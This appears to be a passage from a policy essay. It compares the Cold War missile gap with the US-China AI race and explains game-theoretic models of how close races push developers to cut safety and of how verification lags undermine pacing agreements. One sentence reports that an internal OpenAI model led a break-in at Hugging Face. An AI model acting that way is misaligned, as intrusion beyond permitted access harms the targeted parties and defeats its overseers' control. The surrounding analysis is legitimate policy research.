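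*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, describes how analysts produced such numbers. They could see that the Soviets were testing the SS-6 missile but could not find any outside the test range. They assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely and calculated how many the factories could make. In an estimate issued in February 1960, the low figures represented the output of one factory and the high figures that of two. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June.

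A panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet missile program was deliberate and not a crash effort. The panel had expected 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25. Even so, it thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

The CIA also estimated from American experience that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, which should have been hard to miss. In early 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. U-2s had not photographed large areas, which could explain the missing launch sites but not why there was no sign of the workers and factories. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was overlooking the evidence, and on that view finding nothing did not count against a high forecast.

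The table shows how many deployed ICBMs each group expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1963. The actual number was 91.

| Date of forecast | Air Force | CIA director or majority of agencies | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 640 | 350–450 | 350 |
| August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 |

The Air Force's forecasts were six to eight times too high. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more funding. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that funding, forecast a smaller threat. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests.

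Service rivalry explains only part of the error, because the Army and Navy also forecast too many missiles. The services all assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely. The SS-6 was a good rocket, but it needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. The Soviets decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile, which analysts could not have learned by counting factories.

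A lower estimate was also hard to defend in public. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build and not just what they could build. A week later, senators led by Lyndon Johnson questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about why the basis for the estimates had changed. John F. Kennedy, another senator who supported the Air Force's view, then made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

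### What better observation changed

In May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 before it could photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived that August. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM program was practically nonexistent.

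Analysts revised their estimates slowly. In June 1961, most agencies put the existing Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force put it at 120 or more. The Army and Navy estimated "a few", and the actual number was four. The other agencies' estimates were more than ten times too high, so forecasts that started from them could not have been much more accurate.

In September, better photographs lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, later recalled that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the United States about 40, a ten-to-one gap in America's favor (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

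The correction did not stop the American buildup. Eisenhower had already increased ICBM production, and Kennedy's administration continued the expansion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, decided to build 1,200 ICBMs although his own department's analyses suggested that far fewer would deter an attack, according to the advocacy site Progressive Hub. He rejected a proposal for up to 10,000 from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned numbers still rested on an exaggerated estimate, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. The United States eventually stopped at 1,054. The mistaken forecast helped start the buildup, but it cannot alone explain why the buildup continued after officials knew about the mistake.

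Wohlstetter (1974) notes in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that American analysts also greatly underestimated how many medium-range missiles the Soviets would aim mainly at Europe. For 1963, this error roughly canceled out their overestimate of ICBMs, so they were about right on the total but wrong about which missiles the Soviets would build first.

### A decade of underestimates

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, tested a common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. He collected 51 long-range forecasts that American defense secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 and compared them with what the Soviets deployed. Each forecast gave a range. The middle of the range was too high in only two forecasts, and the top of the range reached the actual number in only nine.

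| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of range, as average share of actual number | Top of range, as average share of actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when officials made the forecasts. Suppose the Soviets have 600 launchers built or begun, an official forecasts a total of 800, and the total turns out to be 1,200. The forecast total is 67 percent of the actual one, but the official expected 200 new launchers and the Soviets added 600. Wohlstetter calculated that the increase forecast at the middle of the range was, on average, a third of the actual increase for ICBMs and just under half for submarine-launched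 missiles.

Wohlstetter thought officials were partly overreacting to the missile gap. They also assumed the Soviets shared the American idea that a few hundred missiles were enough to destroy an enemy's cities and deter an attack. In 1965, when the Soviets had roughly 200 ICBMs, McNamara said there was no sign that they wanted a force as large as America's. By mid-1967, they had 570. In January 1968, the Defense Department expected the growth to slow, and its forecast for 1972 was again far too low. Outside advisers and unnamed officials repeatedly mistook brief pauses in construction for the end of the buildup.

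The 51 forecasts came from a few officials who misjudged the same buildup year after year, so they are not independent tests. Wohlstetter was also arguing for a position. He believed the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States fell back, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. But his figures are enough to refute the claim that American officials always overestimated the buildup.

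He also questioned whether a high estimate always leads to a buildup. McNamara, for example, argued against a large missile defense system because the Soviets could overwhelm it. A higher estimate of Soviet forces therefore weakened the case for building the system.

American forecasts of Soviet missiles erred first one way and then the other. Before Sputnik, analysts expected the first Soviet ICBM test later than it came. They then overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs until 1961 and underestimated it for the next decade. In the 1970s, they overestimated again. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Americans feared that such a force could destroy their missiles in a first strike, but Podvig found that they had seriously overestimated its capability.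 Forecasters of AI gaps may likewise have overreacted to their last mistake.

Satellites helped officials count Soviet launchers much more than they helped them forecast future numbers. Officials could see launchers under construction. ICBM launchers took about a year and a half to finish, and those for submarine-launched missiles took about two and a half years. Officials' mid-range estimates of how many of these launchers would be ready by a given date were on average within 3 percent of the actual number. Their estimates were poor for launchers the Soviets had not yet started, because photographs could not show what Soviet leaders would decide next.

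### The comparison with AI

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026), an article in Foreign Policy, argues that people who expect American pacing to let China win misread what Beijing can do. It suggests that Washington could be making a more basic mistake than it did in the 1950s. Officials then were right to count weapons but counted them badly, whereas officials now may be watching the best models when adoption matters more, as Ding and Chan also argue. China aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what these percentages measure.

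The missile gap is a good warning against assuming that a rival has built all the weapons it could build. It doesn't show whether Americans are overestimating China now, since someone who feared they were underestimating it could cite the forecasts of the 1960s. The race for the atomic bomb is a weaker comparison for AI. A country either has a working bomb or does not, but The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that crossing no single threshold brings a decisive advantage. Anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion would dispute that.

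The comparison between AI and missiles fails mainly because analysts can count missiles but not AI capabilities. Once satellites had photographed the launch sites, the Air Force and the CIA could look for the same objects in the same pictures. AI analysts can test the same models and still disagree about the gap, and they have no equivalent of satellite photographs for models that companies keep private.

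AI analysts are better off than the CIA was in one respect, because they can run a rival's released models themselves, while no American could test an SS-6. Satellites can also find large data centers. But a data center is more like a Soviet missile factory than a launcher, because it shows how much a rival could build but not what it has built.

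## Whether a close race makes competitors take more risk

Around 1980, economists began modeling races between companies competing for a patent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces current models of AI races to that work. A company far behind has little chance of getting the patent, so it tends to give up, and the leader can relax. Companies that are nearly level spend heavily, because a little more effort could decide who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that the harm in many of these models is wasted research by the losers. Competitors in an AI race can also gain speed by taking risks that endanger everyone, so a close race might be dangerous as well as expensive.

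### How the gap limits the leader's safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If disaster is avoided, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity. Suppose both competitors know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety level *s*.

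The laggard can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard undercuts the leader if

*s* − Δ > (1 − η)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/η.

The leader's best choice is a safety level of Δ/η, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than η. A higher level would let the laggard overtake it, and a lower one would only add danger, since the leader already wins.

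Suppose η is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard and losing only 0.1, so the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.125, where winning and losing are both worth 0.025 to the laggard. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, and with a gap of 0.8 it can be completely safe.

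A leader that mistakes a gap of 0.4 for a gap of 0.1 cuts its safety level by three-quarters, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 87.5 percent, even though it would have won anyway. If it instead mistakes a gap of 0.1 for a gap of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and loses. If the laggard notices the mistake, it can win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60 percent, lower than if the leader had known the real gap. If the laggard doesn't notice, it chooses 0.025, as it would against a well-informed leader, and the chance of disaster is 97.5 percent.

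If the two sides differed in enmity, the laggard's enmity would limit how safe the leader could be, because the leader has to choose a safety level that the laggard won't undercut. A leader could therefore become safer without a longer lead if the laggard had less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to companies that promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half, and every company values a donated dollar at 80 percent of a dollar it earns itself. A safe win is then worth 0.9 and a safe loss 0.5, instead of 1 and 0.2. This lowers enmity from 0.8 to about 0.44 and raises the leader's safety at a gap of 0.1 from 0.125 to 0.225. If the winner must donate 90 percent, the leader can be completely safe at that gap. A government that fears military domination would find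 such a promise much less reassuring.

More competitors usually means a smaller gap at the top. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the leading team is ahead of the second by an average of 0.2 when there are two teams and 0.1 when there are five. With η at 0.8, the winner's average safety falls from 0.25 to 0.125. By this reasoning, competition among several American labs could be more dangerous than competition between two countries, unless the labs have much less enmity toward one another than the countries do.

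### Whether competitors should know the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also consider competitors who know only their own capability, or no one's. In their model, each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

If two competitors know nothing about either one's capability, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a competitor's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth η*s*, so the gain is εη*s*/μ. The loss is ε/2, because the competitor would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now less safe. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(2η), so both competitors choose that level, up to a maximum of 1.

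A competitor that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), again capped at 1. Strong competitors are therefore fairly safe, while weak ones take more risk because they expect their rival to be stronger.

The table shows the average chance of disaster for two competitors when η is 0.9.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Neither capability known | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities known |
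|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

In every row, the race is safest when competitors know neither their own capability nor each other's. Whether publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private depends on μ. If each competitor knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, which means both are weak. If they know both capabilities, the winner is also reckless when two strong competitors are close. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so publishing becomes the more dangerous option.

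In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs now know far more, because they constantly test their own models and can run most of the models their rivals have released. They know much less about the models their rivals haven't released.

### What luck changes

In the Armstrong model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck with the same formula as Roussel and colleagues, but write *m*, for decisiveness, in place of 1/σ. A competitor that leads by *d* in performance (capability minus safety) wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5, 73 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 50.

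Early work on the atomic bomb is an example of low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they were spending far more to get it sooner.

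When two competitors are exactly level and know it, the model gives each a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to 1. If η is 0.8, this is 0.25 when *m* is 10, 0.5 when *m* is 5 and 1 when *m* is 2.5. Solving the same equations for other gaps gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Level | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 49% | 39% | 12% |
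| 10 | 75% | 74% | 56% | 18% |
| No luck (Armstrong) | 100% | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |

When luck plays no part, a close race is much more dangerous than an uneven one. The difference shrinks as luck matters more, and in the top row it reverses. Evenly matched competitors are completely safe there, but a laggard cuts corners to make up for its disadvantage and wins often enough to make the uneven race more dangerous.

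Luck also makes a mistaken estimate less harmful. Without luck, a leader that mistakes a gap of 0.4 for 0.1 cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.125. With luck in the model, the drop is smaller, from 0.50 to 0.29 when *m* is 10 and from 0.69 to 0.54 when *m* is 5.

In this model, publishing capabilities leads competitors to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and to cut corners if they learn that they are close. The corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only in very decisive races. In the main example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, publishing lowers the risk until *m* reaches about 6 and raises it beyond that. At that point, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

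Decisiveness matters so much because competitors who know they are level have even odds of winning, and a small cut in safety changes even odds more than lopsided ones. If luck comes to matter more, cutting safety gains them much less, and both quickly become safer. Competitors who know only their own capabilities respond more slowly. The weak ones still expect a stronger rival and take more risk, so private information becomes more dangerous than knowing the race is level.

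The top American labs have traded first place in 2026 without anyone winning the overall race, which suggests that small leads are not yet very decisive. If so, publishing capabilities should lower the risk for now. That could change if automated research turns a small lead into a large one, because close rivals would then have the most to gain from cutting corners, and the published capabilities would show them how close they were.

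Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. After Sputnik publicly showed that the United States was slightly behind, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program a higher priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases are weak tests of the model because they were chosen to illustrate it. South Africa's neighbors, for example, might not have been able to race even if they had known about the weapons.

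The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits AI poorly because labs run powerful and possibly dangerous systems long before anyone wins. In an extension, both competitors' safety levels affect the chance of disaster. If the two levels count equally, neither competitor's capability is known, and η is 0.8, each competitor chooses 40 percent less safety than it would if only the winner's level counted (unless it would be completely safe in both cases). This is because a competitor's caution slows only that competitor, while its rival shares the benefit.

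### The frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues model two states that can wait to deploy a dangerous technology while they learn more about it. Each state passes through three levels of knowledge. At the third level, it can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Before that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A laggard at the first level, however, has only one version to deploy, which it barely understands.

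Suppose a laggard expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster; otherwise it loses later. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing is worth 1 − η, where η is the laggard's enmity toward its rival. With η at 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 and deploying is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it deploys. With η at 0.3, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 0.7 and deploying only 0.65. It would also wait with η at 0.8 if its chance of winning were only 3 percent, because deploying would then be worth about 0.18.

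The most dangerous competitor is a laggard that hates to lose and is capable enough to have a chance of winning. The leader may also hurry, since winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, or wait with a reasonable hope of winning later. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk cheating, and those far behind have given up, but a runner slightly too far back to win fairly might take a shortcut.

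When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the result reverses, and a level race is more dangerous than an uneven one because the laggard deploys nothing until it catches up. With three competitors, two level leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement for some middle values of enmity and capability.

Making the technology safer can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, the laggard deploys only if the chance of disaster in each attempt is below about 17 percent. Lowering that chance from 18 to 16 percent raises the total risk, because the laggard then deploys instead of waiting. This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that rival countries share methods for controlling AI. Sharing is less likely to increase the risk between bitter enemies, since they may be willing to deploy dangerous systems anyway.

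### Why the models disagree

The models give different results for close races mainly because they give the laggard different chances of winning. In the Armstrong model, a laggard that is 0.4 behind chooses a safety level of only 0.1 when η is 0.8. This does no harm because the laggard never wins, so only the leader's safety level matters, and a longer lead always allows a higher one. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard can win or cause a disaster before the leader finishes, so its recklessness is dangerous. The top row of the table above shows the same effect in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues once luck gives the laggard a real chance of winning.

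The two models also differ in timing. Armstrong's competitors choose only once, so evenly matched rivals gain nothing by waiting. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, evenly matched rivals have a reason to be patient because each can hope to reach the safe version first. This assumes that a safe version is within reach. When Stafford and colleagues drop that assumption, the results are largely similar, but a race with a large gap can be more dangerous than one with a small gap.

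This disagreement bears on Amodei's plan to make the American lead as large as possible. If China has almost no chance of winning from behind, a longer lead gives American labs more room for safety. If China still has a chance and considers an American victory nearly as bad as a disaster, a longer lead could turn it from a patient rival into a frustrated one. An even longer lead might make China give up, but the United States would first have to pass through the dangerous range. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap this way and think that reducing enmity may work better.

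None of these models can be used to calculate how much safety a real leader can maintain without losing its lead. Nobody knows whether a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a month or a year, or what values of *m* and η describe the United States and China. The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models also assume that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, some safety work makes AI systems more useful, and accidents can slow a careless lab down. None of the three models covers competitors who act repeatedly without seeing each other's progress, a case that Fudenberg and Koh study.

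### Paying a laggard to hold back

A leader might also share technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states doing AI research, which can cause accidents that harm both. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which would decide the race. In the bargain they study, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays the same, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without doing the research. If either side cheats, the bargain ends and they race.

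A laggard that is too close to the leader would rather try to win than accept a bargain, and a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one example, the laggard refuses if it is one discovery behind and the leader refuses if the gap is three or more, so the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two. The effect appears when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, but not so valuable that nobody would cooperate.

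High stakes can make a bargain possible. In the same example, if losing the race is only a quarter as bad, there is no gap at which the competitors can reach a bargain, because the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to share its discoveries.

Paying the laggard in money is less reliable than sharing technology. The leader would keep advancing while the laggard stood still, and once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. With shared technology, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

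The bargain can hold despite some cheating. The laggard may gain little from secret research when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious damage, even if the leader can't detect that research. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing.

The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts contained only the ban on spreading weapons. The superpowers added the promise of civilian help after objections from countries that could have built a bomb within years. Historians disagree about whether the treaty was an exchange. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

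A similar deal over AI would be hard to arrange while China can learn so much from American models by distillation, because China already gets part of what the United States would offer without having to hold back in return. If the new measures against distillation work, the United States will have more to offer. But a deal would then require it to share newly protected technology with the country it most fears will catch up.

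### Races without a calculating player

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate developers who copy whichever behavior earns the most, rather than assuming that competitors work out their best strategy. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one (here *s* is speed, not safety), but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. The first to finish gets the prize, and developers who finish together share it.

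In a short race, where the final prize matters most, the outcome depends on how many times faster unsafe developers are than safe ones (*s*) and on the probability that an unsafe developer has a setback (*p*). Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, because speed brings the prize sooner but a setback can destroy it. Safe behavior spreads only under a stricter condition, *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize unless it has a setback. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behavior takes over.

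When the prize is many steps away, the smaller rewards along the way matter more, and safe behavior usually wins if the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough. The developers in this model all start level, so it can't show how a gap affects risk-taking. But it suggests that, with the same gap between them, competitors will take more risk if they believe the finish is near than if they believe it is far off.

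### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on ordinary contests often find that people take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, although the results depend on the details. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a game closer to an AI race. It analyzes the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each running a company.

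In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

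Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The strongest pattern in the later analysis was imitation. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, seeing the rival play Unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 percent.

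The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included each player's first choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of an Unsafe choice.

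The experiment also can't show which model is right. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both competitors. And the analysis tested only for a steady change in risk-taking as a player moved from behind to ahead, so it could not have detected a peak when players were level or when one was moderately behind.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game, sometimes with three to five players. The models showed no common response to being ahead or behind. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, to 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. In a test of another small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out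 how a move would change the game only 22 percent of the time. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of what a government or a company would do.

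## Whether competitors can hold back when progress is hidden

Labs can change speed at any time in response to their rivals, which one-shot race models leave out. A lab can therefore hold back on the condition that its rival does too, but this is useful only if the lab can see whether its rival is holding back.

### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms and a safety threshold, which is the highest level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, between zero and one, where one is a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the frontier moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

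A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's own profits grow by 30 percent a year and its rival's shrink by 20 percent a year, and that *g* is 0.5, so a firm that paces develops at half speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, each firm's profits grow by 5 percent a year without any danger. If only one paces, its profits shrink by 5 percent a year.

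Each firm therefore loses 5 points of growth if they pace together, and a firm that paces alone loses 15. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, these two losses mark the boundaries between three regions.

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Stable strategies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing together pays more than pacing together, and either firm can secure that much by racing |
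| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing | Both firms prefer to pace together, but pacing alone against a rival that always races costs too much |
| Above 15% | Pacing | The leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

For as long as the leader is ahead, its own capability determines how great the danger is. It can therefore gain by slowing down even if no one else does, whereas a laggard that slows down doesn't reduce the danger.

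In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the growth a firm gets from its own progress (0.3 here) and β is the growth it loses from its rival's progress (0.2). Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms have less speed to give up. If *g* were 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 6 percent.

The pacing strategy requires the leader to give up its lead. With *g* at 0.5, a leader that is at the threshold and six months ahead drops to half speed. The follower catches up a year later, and both then move at half speed. Amodei would end a slowdown when the lead runs out, but in this model the follower starts to slow down only at that point.

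In the middle region, the follower might instead keep racing, but the leader can sometimes slow down to find out without losing much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The risk in that example is close to the upper boundary, and the leader would lose more at a lower risk.

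Whether a leader holds back also depends on how far above the threshold it is. A leader slightly above it may stop and wait for safety research to catch up. If it is far above, waiting means years of lost growth and continued danger from the systems it already has, so it keeps racing.

### What secrecy is worth to a cheat

Suppose two firms agree to develop AI at a fraction *g* of full speed, and each sees the other's progress only after a lag *L*, when the other deploys its internal model. If one firm secretly moves to full speed, it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by the time the other notices. With *g* at 0.5 and a lag of six months, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. The honest firm can respond by racing, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never catches up.

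The lag matters only in the middle region. At a low risk, the firms would not pace even if they could see everything, and at a high enough risk they can pace however long the lag is. In between, there is a longest lag at which pacing survives. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition with the numbers above, for firms that discount future profits by 15 percent a year, gives these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
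|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

These limits shrink if the industry moves faster. If profits, risk and discounting all changed ten times as fast, every limit would be a tenth as long, so 5.8 years would become seven months and six months would become less than three weeks.

Real lags are long enough to matter between American labs. Anthropic publicly released a model similar to Mythos Preview three and a half months after it first used Mythos Preview internally. With *g* at 0.5, a lag of that length would let a lab that cheated gain almost two months.

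Firms can therefore benefit from letting others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, who would track a lab's internal research. Amodei's plan includes such evaluators, but they would shorten the lag only if rivals quickly learned that a lab had sped up. An evaluator who reported only on safety practices would not shorten the lag.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes giving outsiders, including competing labs' safety teams, access to labs' internal models. It argues that a rule for American labs alone would already help with pacing. It points out that an internal OpenAI model led the break-in at Hugging Face, and that other labs' safety teams might have found problems that OpenAI missed. But competitors could learn from the models they access, so labs would probably resist giving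 access to competitors more than to evaluators.

Transparency doesn't guarantee restraint. With any lag, it remains a stable outcome for both firms to race even when the risk is high, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never resume development once they stop. In the model, the danger comes only from developing new systems, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

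If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will race past the point where the monthly gain in profits equals the monthly risk of disaster. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of disaster. The firm would stop if its rival had already stopped. Both firms know this, so either can end the race by stopping first.

When news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, one stable outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though better outcomes remain possible. In one example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and news of a stop would have to take an average of 15 units to arrive before never stopping became a stable outcome. With much shorter delays, stopping is attractive because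 a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but the one that stops later ends up with the better technology. Each firm therefore holds out in the hope that the other will stop first, in a war of attrition. The faster the news, the less a firm gains by holding out, so the firms overshoot the ceiling by less.

This assumes that each firm knows its rival is willing to stop. If the rival might be a type that never stops, faster news can prolong the race. A firm can keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives faster. Both firms may then keep racing because each is waiting for the other to stop first.

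In one example, each firm thinks its rival is only 8 percent likely to be willing to stop. The firms can still stop together if news takes, on average, less than about 0.6 units of time or more than about 2.3, but between those values they always race to disaster. Faster news can therefore prevent stopping, but only under extreme distrust, since this effect disappears if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop above about 12 percent.

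The results also change if existing systems stay dangerous after both firms stop. A firm then weighs the danger the next step would add, because it faces the present danger either way. Firms that already face a severe and permanent risk have less to lose, so they race for longer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing systems also stay dangerous, but safety research eventually catches up with them, and a higher risk favors pacing.

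### How long a pause between countries can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep a mutual pause if either might secretly break it. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and respond.

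This window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, which would let a secret project move faster. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the agreement can hold only until about month 19, when the window falls below 6.9 months.

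Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also do matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last until about month 25.

The gap determines how much warning the leader gets. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that overestimates its compute advantage could therefore sign an agreement that it cannot safely monitor.

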